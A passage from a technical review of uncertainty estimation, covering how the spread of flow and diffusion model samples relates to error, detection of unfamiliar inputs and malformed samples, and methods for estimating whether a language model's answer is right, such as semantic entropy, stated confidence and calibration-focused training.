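For a single quantity, the mean of the samples can serve as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty score. If the samples follow the true distribution, the expected squared error of the mean equals the variance of the samples. Using one random sample as the prediction doubles the expected squared error, because the sample and the true value both vary.

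Percentiles of the samples give an interval, though a rough one if there are few samples. The range from the smallest to the largest of 19 samples has a 90% chance of containing a 20th sample. For a flow model of a single quantity, two runs are enough to get an interval. The model's paths cannot cross, so a path that starts at the 97.5th percentile of the noise ends at the 97.5th percentile of the outputs. If the noise is standard normal, runs started from −1.96 and 1.96 give the ends of a 95% interval.

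Outputs made of many numbers have no such percentiles, but a developer can build a region from nearest neighbours. For a 90% region, the program measures the distance from each sample to the nearest other sample and takes the 90th percentile of these distances as a radius. The region contains every point within that radius of at least one sample.

For images, a map of the standard deviation at each pixel shows where the samples differ. Pixel differences can exaggerate the uncertainty, because two images that look the same to a person may differ in most of their pixels. The mean of the samples can also be a poor prediction, since the average of several sharp images is usually blurred.

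### Three sources of spread

Some of the spread may reflect randomness in the world. *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer* (Park, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model captures such randomness, using two simulated physical systems with random forces, so that the same input leads to different outcomes. They attached a small diffusion model to a network that predicts the outcome, trained on 10,000 examples, and compared the model's spread with 64 actual outcomes for each of 32 test inputs. The typical error in the predicted standard deviation was 29% for one system and 36% for the other, on a scale where a model with no spread scores 100%. The spread was informative but far from exact, even with plenty of training data from the same distribution as the test inputs.

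When the input fully determines the outcome, any spread among the samples must come from the model. Park and colleagues treat this spread as a rough sign of what the model has not learned, and stress that it is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

Spread can also reflect the developer's choice of noise level rather than the world's randomness or the model's ignorance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Image Generation*, built a model that takes a photograph of untreated cells and generates an image of how they would look after a drug treatment. The training data contain no photographs of the same cells before and after treatment, so they show what treated cells look like in general, but not how much the outcome should vary for one particular group of cells. The variation among the model's samples for that group depends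 on how much noise the developer adds during training and sampling. Wu and colleagues therefore use the spread only to rank inputs.

### How underfitting turns into spread

*Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (Sharma, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the second source, the model's ignorance. It examines flow models that underfit, meaning that the network has learned the broad trend of the data but missed the finer detail. Underfitting is common because neural networks learn broad trends first and developers often stop training early.

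Suppose two neighbouring inputs have deterministic outcomes, +1 for one and −1 for the other, and the model does not yet distinguish the inputs. An ordinary regression network trained on squared error predicts 0 for both and gives no indication of its error. A flow model draws +1 half the time and −1 half the time for each input. The mean of its samples is also 0, so the squared error of the mean is 1, which equals the variance of the samples. Because neither outcome was random, all of this apparent data uncertainty is model uncertainty.

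The samples end at +1 or −1 rather than at 0 because of where the training examples lie. Near the start of a path, both inputs produce nearly the same noisy points, so the network learns a velocity between the one towards +1 and the one towards −1. Later the paths separate. With standard normal noise, a point at 0.5 halfway through is about seven times as likely to be on a path to +1 as on one to −1. The velocity learned at that point therefore mostly follows the examples heading for +1, and the sample keeps moving towards +1.

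Sharma and colleagues prove that this happens under idealized conditions. They write the smoothed velocity as an average over neighbouring inputs $c'$, weighted both by closeness to $c$ and by how likely each $c'$ is to produce the current point. Following these velocities gives a mixture of the neighbours' true outcome distributions. If $\mu(c)$ is the true mean for input $c$, and $\hat\mu(c)$ and $\hat x$ are the model's mean and samples, then

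$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat x\mid c)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}(x\mid c)\big]+\mathbb{E}_c\big[(\hat\mu(c)-\mu(c))^2\big]$$

On average over inputs, the variance of the samples is at least the true variance plus the squared bias of the mean. For outputs with several dimensions, the same holds in every direction.

The proof splits the variance of the mixture into two parts. One is the neighbours' average noise, which equals the true noise once averaged over all inputs. The other is the variation among the neighbours' true means, and the remaining step shows that this is at least as large as the squared bias on average. The theorem needs several assumptions:

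- The training data are unlimited, and the only fault in the velocity is smoothing across inputs. The model can depend on time and on the current point as flexibly as necessary.
- The weights given to neighbouring inputs are never negative, and their pattern is the same at every time and every point along the path, apart from the adjustment for likelihood.
- The smoothing is symmetric, so that $c'$ influences $c$ as much as $c$ influences $c'$ once the frequency of each input is taken into account. It also has to be a "positive" operator, which rules out, for example, simply swapping the outcomes of two inputs.
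- The starting noise does not depend on the input, the outputs have finite variance, and the mixture is smooth enough for the velocities to determine it uniquely.

Real networks satisfy these conditions only approximately. Sharma and colleagues fitted weights of this form to the velocities of trained networks on a one-dimensional problem. The match was close for most of the path and got worse towards the end, but the final distributions still looked very similar.

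The inequality holds on average but can fail for a single input. Suppose three inputs have deterministic outcomes of 0, 0 and 3, and the model samples equally from these three values for each input. The samples then have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2 for every input. The squared errors of the mean are 1, 1 and 4, which also average 2. But the squared error for the third input is twice the variance, and the variance is the same for all three inputs, so it gives no way to rank them by error.

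### The evidence for flow models' intervals

In their first experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained on about 100 points from a curve with slow and fast oscillations and little noise. An ordinary regression network and a flow model both missed the fast oscillations, but the flow model's samples spread out to cover them. The researchers then varied the amount of smoothing by stopping training earlier, by penalizing rapid changes across inputs, and by replacing the network with a classical smoothing method. They repeated this on four functions, and less smoothing led to less variance every time.

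Across all these settings, the correlation between excess variance and squared bias was 0.85. Each data point is one model, with both quantities averaged over inputs. The correlation is therefore evidence that worse-fitting models have larger excess variance, but it provides little evidence about whether a given model's variance is larger for its worst predictions. On the single-output tasks described below, the researchers compared individual predictions and found that those with larger variance also tended to have larger squared errors.

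They also compared the flow model with four standard methods: a network that outputs a mean and variance, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of five networks, and a variational network. To make the comparison fair, they stopped training each model when the squared bias of its mean was between 0.45 and 0.50, roughly the error from missing the fast oscillation altogether. All four standard methods centred their spread on the smoothed mean, while the flow model put much of its probability near the peaks and troughs of the oscillation, where most of the true outcomes lie. The flow model's interval coverage stayed close to the stated level throughout the underfitting stage, but the coverage of the other four deviated substantially.

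The example with outcomes of +1 and −1 shows why the shape of the distribution matters. A bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has the right variance, but its 50% interval runs from −0.67 to 0.67 and contains neither outcome, though its 95% interval contains both. With a little noise around each outcome, the flow model's 50% interval runs from the middle of the lower cluster to the middle of the upper one, so it contains half of the outcomes. Methods that learn quantiles directly could in principle do the same, but none of the four competitors was such a method.

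Sharma and colleagues then tested coverage in three applications:

| Application | Predicted output | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation | The average reward a simulated robot will collect after a given action | Three environments with 200,000 examples each |
| Cell perturbation | Gene activity in a cell after a genetic change, a drug or an immune signal | Three datasets, with outputs of 50 or 100 numbers |
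| Robot control | The next eight movements of an arm pushing a T-shaped block | One simulated task |

In all three, the 75%, 90% and 95% intervals or regions had coverage near or above the stated level on validation data until the model began to overfit. The flow model's intervals were narrower than intervals with the same width for every input, and about as wide as those from quantile regression. Conformal correction, which adjusts intervals using held-out cases, changed them very little.

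With further training, coverage fell below the stated level on the validation data but stayed at or above it on the training data, so a developer who checks only the training data would miss the problem. Sharma and colleagues marked the end of the safe period with a rule of thumb based on when the validation loss stops improving, using different thresholds for different applications. Their theorem concerns average variance and does not guarantee coverage, even for a model that underfits. The validation cases came from the same sources as the training cases, so the good coverage applies to familiar inputs.

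The spread of an underfitted flow model's samples is thus a reasonable estimate of total error on such inputs. A developer cannot use it to decide whether to collect more data, because blurred inputs and truly random outcomes can produce identical samples.

### Spread against error in forecasts

Weather forecasters divide the spread of a set of forecasts by its typical error. The ratio should be close to 1, and a lower value means the forecasts are overconfident. Park and colleagues computed this ratio for two chaotic systems which, like the weather, amplify small errors. These were the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional model of irregular waves, and Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional turbulent fluid. The learned models were trained to predict one time step ahead and then produced 100-step forecasts by taking their own output as the next input.

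| Model | Waves: spread/error | Waves: forecast error | Fluid: spread/error | Fluid: forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small diffusion model on top of a prediction network | 0.949 | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.426 |
| Diffusion model of the full grid | 0.961 | 0.395 | 0.601 | 0.369 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.975 | 0.384 | 0.546 | 0.463 |
| Network with a mean and spread for each point | 0.550 | 0.354 | 0.167 | 0.492 |

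Both diffusion models had about the right spread for the waves but too little for the fluid. A spread-to-error ratio of 0.62 means the typical error was 1.6 times the spread. If the errors followed a bell curve, intervals meant to contain 95% of true values would contain about 78%. Both systems are deterministic, so the missing spread is uncertainty about the models' own errors.

Monte Carlo dropout had a ratio just as close to 1 for the waves, so a model doesn't have to be generative to have good spread. Like the expected normalized calibration error, the ratio can be perfect even for a model that gives every forecast the same spread.

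### Unfamiliar inputs and confident invention

A model that blurs neighbouring inputs together produces varied samples only if those inputs have different outcomes. When a new input is far from the training data, the model may treat it like a group of familiar inputs that all have much the same outcome. Its samples will then agree closely, whether or not they are right. For example, a model trained to reconstruct knee scans from healthy people only could generate twenty nearly identical healthy knees for a patient with a torn ligament.

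Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, call this silent extrapolation. They cite a neural weather model that was trained without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above and forecast mild conditions when given the start of a Category 5 storm. In their own experiment, flow models forecast maps of surface temperature six hours ahead, using the ERA5 archive of past weather. They added artificial hot spots to normally cold regions, which made the starting conditions physically impossible, but an ordinary flow model still produced plausible forecasts.

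They then measured how well several scores separated the altered inputs from normal ones. They ran the same test on a simpler problem, in which the model predicts the next ten positions of a point moving along a spiral and the invalid inputs lie off the spiral.

| Score | AUROC, spiral | AUROC, temperature maps |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood the flow model gives to its output | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Deviation of the path from a straight line | 0.59 | 0.60 |
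| Disagreement among three flow models | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Deviation of the path, after special training | 0.998 | 0.991 |

An ordinary flow model gives almost no warning through its likelihood or the shape of its paths. Tsakonas and colleagues explain this by the smoothness of neural networks, since a small change to the input can change the velocities only slightly. The special training, called Diverging Flows, deliberately breaks this smoothness:

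1. For each training input, it searches for a small change that makes the velocity as wrong as possible.
2. It penalizes the network unless the velocity for the changed input differs from the correct one by a set margin, in both size and direction.
3. At prediction time, it compares the path with the straight line between its start and end. Valid inputs have fairly straight paths, while invalid ones have strongly curved paths.

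This hardly affected forecasts for valid inputs, whose mean squared error was 0.00082, compared with 0.00081 for the ordinary model. A threshold that accepted 95% of valid inputs accepted only 1.6% of the altered temperature maps. Detection was somewhat harder in an experiment where the valid inputs were handwritten digits. The AUROC was 0.96 to 0.99 for pictures of clothing and 0.86 to 0.89 for Japanese characters, whose strokes resemble those of digits.

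As with distances in feature space, detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from finding wrong predictions. Nothing in the training makes the path bend for a normal weather map that the model forecasts badly. The temperature anomalies were also artificial, and a real storm outside the training data might be much harder to distinguish from ordinary weather.

Wu and colleagues, who generated photographs of treated cells, came closer to measuring errors. They used dropout to obtain several versions of the model, drew several images from each version, and split the variance into a part within versions and a part between them. With four images per version, sampling noise adds a quarter of the variance within versions to the part between them. To reduce this, they ran the model with each noise sequence and also with the same sequence multiplied by −1, so that many of the random deviations cancel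 in the average.

Wu and colleagues tested whether these variances could separate badly drawn images, which came from unfamiliar inputs, from images drawn for familiar inputs. The variance between versions was usually lower for the bad images, the opposite of what one would expect from an uncertainty score, so they reversed the score to treat low variance as the warning.

| Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, low variance between versions | AUROC, low variance within versions |
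|---|---|---|
| New treatments and changed brightness (BBBC021 dataset) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Changed brightness (BBBC021) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| New cell lines (JUMP dataset) | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Changed brightness (JUMP) | 0.89 | 0.31 |

The normal rule of distrusting images with a high variance between versions would have given an AUROC of 0.11 to 0.21, far worse than guessing. The direction in which the variance shifts is not reliable either. When brightness was changed in the JUMP dataset, the variance within versions rose while the variance between versions fell, so Wu and colleagues advise rechecking the direction in any new setting. A variant of their score that flags unusually high or low variance avoids this problem but detects fewer bad images.

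Part of this success may come from recognising unfamiliar inputs rather than bad images, since the two groups compared differed in both respects. But one result suggests otherwise: the model handled cells from new laboratory plates well, and no score distinguished them from familiar inputs.

The generated images had low variance but showed the wrong drug effect. With new treatments and changed brightness, a classifier that recognises how a drug acts from the appearance of the cells was much less accurate on the generated images than on real ones.

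### Finding malformed samples

When someone asks a model for a picture of a guinea pig, there is no single correct image to compare with the result. An error means a picture that is malformed or shows the wrong thing. The spread among samples is of little use for finding such errors, because good pictures of guinea pigs should differ from one another, so the uncertainty score has to apply to one particular sample.

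*Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the starting noise fixed and changes the model. It uses a Laplace approximation for the network's last layer to draw five alternative sets of weights, and generates an image from the same noise with each set. If the image stays the same, the result depends little on details of the weights that the training data left undetermined. To avoid counting irrelevant pixel differences, the method compares the images using features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

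To test their uncertainty score, they generated 12,000 images and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. They measured the quality of these images mainly with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated images with those of real ones and is lower for better batches. Their uncertainty score improved the batch more than earlier uncertainty methods did, and about as much as scores based on an image's distance from real images. But FID describes a whole batch, so an improvement doesn't show how many of the rejected images were bad.

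Generating every image several times is expensive. Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, instead train the network to output a variance $\sigma_t^2$ along with each velocity. They add up this variance along the path. Over a step of length $\Delta t$, the variance of each pixel or feature changes approximately as

$$v_{t+\Delta t}\approx v_t+\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t^2+2\,\Delta t\,J_t\,v_t$$

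where $J_t$ is the rate at which the velocity changes with the current value. The second term adds new uncertainty. The third is negative where the flow draws nearby paths together, which reduces the uncertainty from earlier steps, and positive where it pushes them apart. The result is a map that shows which parts of an image are most uncertain.

Han and colleagues checked whether uncertain patches of an image were also far from any patch in real images. The table gives rank correlations for their method and two earlier methods that they adapted to flow models. One of these, BayesDiff, draws new weights from a Laplace approximation at every step, and the other measures how sensitive the model is to small disturbances.

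| Dataset | Learned velocity variance | BayesDiff | Sensitivity to disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.51 | −0.57 |
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 pixels | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.32 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 pixels | 0.54 | 0.18 | −0.47 |

The negative values mean that the sensitivity method gave lower uncertainty to patches further from real images. For whole images, a CLIP-based version of the learned variance had correlations of 0.24 to 0.44, similar to the 0.35 to 0.42 of Jazbec and colleagues' method. On the larger ImageNet images, the CLIP-based version took about twice as much computation as ordinary sampling, while Jazbec and colleagues' method took nearly seven times as much. The CLIP-based version's low correlation on CIFAR-10, 0.24, is partly due to approximations in the variance formula. It rose to 0.35 when the researchers drew random velocities at each step and compared the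 resulting images directly.

Distance from real images is an imperfect measure of error, because a good picture of an unusual subject is also far from most real pictures. The filtering tests by Han and colleagues show this drawback: as they removed more of the uncertain images, a larger share of the rest resembled real images, but the rest covered less of the variety in real images. FID improved on ImageNet and got worse on CIFAR-10.

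Tests in which each sample is definitely right or wrong are more informative. *Flowing with Confidence* (de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues, 2026) provides three. Its method also computes a variance in a single run, by adding learned noise to the network's layers and calculating how the noise passes through them. The tasks were to find points outside the dark squares of a checkerboard pattern, handwritten digits that a classifier does not recognise as the requested digit, and generated crystals that would be stable. Each task is scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average share of selected samples that belong to the target group. Random selection would score the group's share of all samples.

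| Score | Runs per sample | Misplaced points | Wrong digits | Stable crystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Three summaries of the variance, without labels | 1 | 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Small model trained on the variance and labelled samples | 1 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 0.55 | 0.11 | not tested |

Without labels, the variance worked well on the checkerboard but did about as well as chance, or worse, on digits and crystals. A small additional model, trained on samples already labeled good or bad, did about twice as well as chance on both. That could save effort in a search for new materials, where checking one candidate may take days of computation. But on average, more than 90% of the digits this model flagged as wrong would be fine.

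Checking for irregular sampling paths takes the least computation. *FlowGuard* (Li and Boström, 2025) rejects a sample when its velocity jumps by more than a calibrated threshold between steps. The check uses only numbers the model has already computed, and it can stop a bad sample before the model finishes generating it. On CIFAR-10, it lowered FID by at most 2.8%. Because FID is measured over a whole batch, this small gain doesn't show what share of the malformed images the check caught.

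## Estimating whether a language model's answer is right

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This resembles softmax confidence, but it is the probability of producing that exact text, not the probability that the text is true.

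The probability a model gives an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is right, partly because one answer has many wordings. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France many times, and it writes "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 25% of the time. All three answers are right, but none has a probability above 40%. Some questions also have several right answers. If someone asks for a desert animal and the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 suitable ones, each gets only 5%, even though all of them are right. But a popular misconception can have a high probability because it appears often in the training text.

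### The methods and what they need

Methods for estimating whether an answer is right differ in the access they need and in how often the model has to run.

| Method | What the developer needs | Extra runs per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities of the tokens in the answer | None |
| Self-check | The probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or only the text of the reply | One short run |
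| Stated confidence | The text | None, if the model states it with the answer |
| Agreement among samples | The text | 3 to 20 in the studies below |
| Semantic entropy | The text, and a second model that compares meanings | About 10 to 20, plus the comparisons |
| Probe on internal activations | The network itself and labelled answers | None or one |
| Classifier on past correctness | Labelled answers to earlier questions | Those of the scores it uses |

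Token probabilities require no extra computation, but their product shrinks as answers get longer. The average log probability, usually reported as perplexity, removes most of this effect but can hide an error. In "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911", only the year may be uncertain, and the high probabilities of the other tokens raise the average. In multiple-choice questions, the answer is a single letter, so wording doesn't matter and the letters' probabilities work like class probabilities.

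In a self-check, the developer shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ask for only "Yes" or "No" and compute

$$c=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "No" has 0.10 and the rest goes to other tokens, the confidence is 0.30 divided by the total of 0.40, or 0.75. Xie and colleagues did the same with the class labels in classification tasks. Across seven benchmarks, dividing by the total raised the average AUROC for detecting errors from 0.54 to 0.75 for Google's Gemma 3 4B and from 0.755 to 0.806 for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, but made no difference for GLM-4 9B.

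Stated confidence is a number that the model writes in its reply, such as "90%". This method works with any model, but the number depends on how the developer words the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words. The number changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and for 4% to 9% of answers it crossed a threshold of 0.8.

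A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that uses the network's activations to predict whether the answer is right. Activations are the numbers that the network's layers compute while processing the text. Training a probe requires access to them, which outside developers don't have for most commercial models.

### Semantic entropy

If a model gives different answers each time someone asks the same question, it is probably guessing. Counting how many samples match the original answer is the simplest way to use this. Semantic entropy goes further by grouping the samples by meaning:

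1. The developer samples several answers, with the randomness set high enough for them to vary.
2. A second model compares the answers and puts those with the same meaning in one group.
3. The developer calculates the entropy of the groups' shares, just as for class probabilities.

Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.3+0.1\ln0.1)=0.307+0.361+0.230=0.898\text{ nats}$$

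If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy without grouping would be $\ln 10$, or 2.303 nats, even if they all meant the same thing. Grouping the answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from raising the entropy.

Semantic entropy gives a single score for the question, so it is 0.898 nats whether the user gets an answer from the group of six or the one that no other sample supports. Counting how many other samples agree with the user's answer does distinguish these two cases.

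A more serious limitation is that semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats. If all ten samples give Sydney as the capital of Australia, they form a single group and the entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten gave Canberra. More samples do not help if they all contain the same mistake. Ensemble disagreement has the same weakness, even though an ensemble's predictions come from separate networks rather than from one.

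It is not rare for a model to repeat a wrong answer every time it is sampled. Meyer and colleagues gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 99 trivia questions from TriviaQA, then sampled three more answers to each question. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong and repeated its mistake in all three extra samples on four of them. Claude Sonnet 5 got eight wrong and did the same on two.

Agreement with the three samples had an error AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence, which needed no extra runs, reached 0.96 and 0.94. A self-check in which the models reported a probability reached 0.92 and 0.96. The models made too few errors to establish whether stated confidence or the self-check is better. Agreement scored lower than both, partly because three samples allow only four different scores, which produces many ties.

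The study also shows that the measured error rate depends on how answers are graded. Matching against the answer key marked 26 of the original 200 answers wrong. The researchers checked these by hand and found that seven were right and two more answered a question whose correct answer is disputed.

### Comparisons between methods

No score is consistently best in larger comparisons. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 16 scores on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. Two measures of how similar the samples are to one another, Deg and EigV, had the best average rank over seven evaluation measures. But three of the seven measure calibration, and most of the scores are not meant to be probabilities, so the overall ranking is weak evidence of how well a score finds errors. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, Deg, EigV and semantic entropy each had an error AUROC of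 0.70, while perplexity, computed from a single answer, had 0.71. On a set of 164 programming problems, perplexity had 0.64 and the two similarity measures had 0.55, though the margins of error were wide.

Different scores also do well on different kinds of questions, which suggests combining them. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) trained a small classifier to do this, using either logistic regression or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. For each new question, the method finds the 20 most similar questions in a set for which somebody has already graded the model's answers. It gives the classifier those grades, the degree of similarity and the scores from other methods.

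The table shows error AUROCs for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The third column gives the best score among three methods, including semantic entropy, that compare the meanings of 21 responses.

| Dataset | Model's own confidence | Best meaning-based score | Classifier with all inputs | Classifier without the extra samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.747 |
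| SciQ (multiple choice) | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.894 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.667 |

Across these datasets and three sizes of GPT-4.1, the classifier beat the better of the two existing scores in 11 of 12 cases, by 0.03 on average. Without the extra samples, it improved on the model's own confidence by only about 0.015, so past correctness contributes less than the main result suggests. But a developer has to grade some answers anyway to test any score, and the classifier takes almost no time to run.

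Calibration improved more. On Natural Questions, the calibration error fell from 0.322 for GPT-4.1's own confidence to 0.029. Temperature scaling of GPT-4.1's confidence did about as well on three of the four datasets.

### Questions with several right answers, or none

The tests so far mostly use questions with one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also examined other kinds of question, using 539 questions in three versions. The first version has a single right answer. The second accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification, and any definite answer counts as wrong.

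The researchers tested 16 scores on five models and used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well each score ranked errors. The ratio is 0 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one. The table gives averages over the models for four of the scores. Semantic density rates a particular answer by how close in meaning the other sampled answers are to it.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
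|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores got worse on average both for questions with several equally good answers and for unclear questions, but for opposite reasons. When a question has $N$ equally good answers, each has a probability of about $1/N$, so even a right answer has an uncertainty of about $\ln N$ nats. The samples also disagree, as they should, and both effects make right answers look like guesses. When questions were unclear, the models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and kept to it, so their answers looked more certain than wrong answers to clear questions.

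Stated confidence should avoid the first problem, since it concerns only the answer given. Yet its performance fell the most on average, though the drop ranged from fairly small for GPT-4.1 to severe for Llama 3.3 70B. A smaller test of the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, limited to methods that need only text, found the same kind of decline.

### How training changes confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text. They usually then train it further with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives rewards for good ones. These two methods shift the model's probabilities in different directions.

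Suppose that for a certain kind of question, A is the right answer in 70% of cases and B in the rest, and the model cannot tell which case it has. If it gives A a probability of $p$, the average loss in supervised fine-tuning is

$$-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=0.7$, the true frequency. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, reinforcement learning instead maximizes

$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$$

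This is highest at $p=1$, so the model earns the most reward by choosing A every time, but its probability of 1 no longer reflects A's 70% chance of being right.

Xie and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B further on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

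| Additional training | Accuracy | Error AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Reinforcement learning left the error AUROC unchanged and slightly lowered the calibration error, so these numbers don't support the claim in the summary of *Know When You're Wrong* that reinforcement learning degrades confidence. Only direct preference optimization made the ranking worse. Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the comparison can't show how that earlier training affected its confidence.

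Supervised fine-tuning produces a large gain, but the training data covered the same seven benchmarks and included the self-check question. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the gain carries over to other tasks.

The original model's confidences were mostly near 0 or 1, which makes a threshold hard to use. In one application, the system looked up documents whenever the self-check confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the look-up rate only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%.

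Token-based confidence may bunch more tightly near 1 as models get larger. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it often approaches 1 in larger models trained to follow instructions. As these models grow, it also correlates less with the confidence they express in words. In base models, which have only learned to predict text, that correlation generally rises with size.

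### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating accurate confidence. In a method called RLCR, the model states a confidence $c$ after its answer and receives

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one costs 0.81. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward works out to

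$$p^2-(c-p)^2$$

The best stated confidence is therefore $c=p$, and a model that states it still earns more by getting more answers right.

In practice, a model can learn only from the confidence values it states during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. They prove that how strongly training encourages or discourages each value is proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states 0.95 in 99% of cases, the reward hardly changes the confidence it states. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

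CalibSFT is a proposed round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for an answer is the average of the question's success rate and the answer's grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, the target is 0.8 for its right answers and 0.3 for its wrong ones. The training data contain the same number of examples for each target value. The model learns the confidence from all the answers, but the reasoning only from the right ones.

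| Training of Qwen3-8B | Error AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Error AUROC, general questions | Calibration error, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Reinforcement learning for right answers only | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

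All of this training used mathematics problems. CalibSFT alone improved error ranking in mathematics but worsened it on general questions. This is a reason for caution about the supervised fine-tuning result of Xie and colleagues. Adding CalibSFT improved both measures for all five confidence rewards that Wang and colleagues tried, but the best combination reached an error AUROC of only 0.74 on general questions.

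Part of the problem is that the model writes its confidence as text. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. If a model would write "0.9" with a probability of 60% and "0.5" with a probability of 40%, a single reply contains only one of these numbers. Their weighted average, 0.74, is more informative. Computing such averages from the digit probabilities, with no further training, raised the error AUROC in mathematics from 0.64 to 0.77 for the original Qwen3-8B and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning.

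Their own method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and calculates the confidence from their logits:

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}$$

This number changes smoothly with the network's weights, so training can adjust it directly by regression instead of waiting for the model to sample a better value. Reinforcement learning still trains the answers. The table shows how many of the accepted answers were wrong when a user accepted the most confident 80%. DCPO, a competing method, rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately.

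| Method | Errors, mathematics | Errors, programming | Usable thresholds, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 3.8% | 31.4% | 372 |
| DCPO | 5.9% | 32.1% | 22 |
| RLCR | 9.0% | 39.2% | 15 |
| Reinforcement learning for right answers only | 8.5% | 34.8% | 21 |

CREDO's error rates are lower partly because its answers are more accurate, and its lead over DCPO in programming is within the margin of error at this acceptance rate. CREDO has a clearer advantage in offering more usable thresholds. When a method produces only 15 distinct confidence values, a user often can't choose an acceptance rate close to the one they want.

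### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

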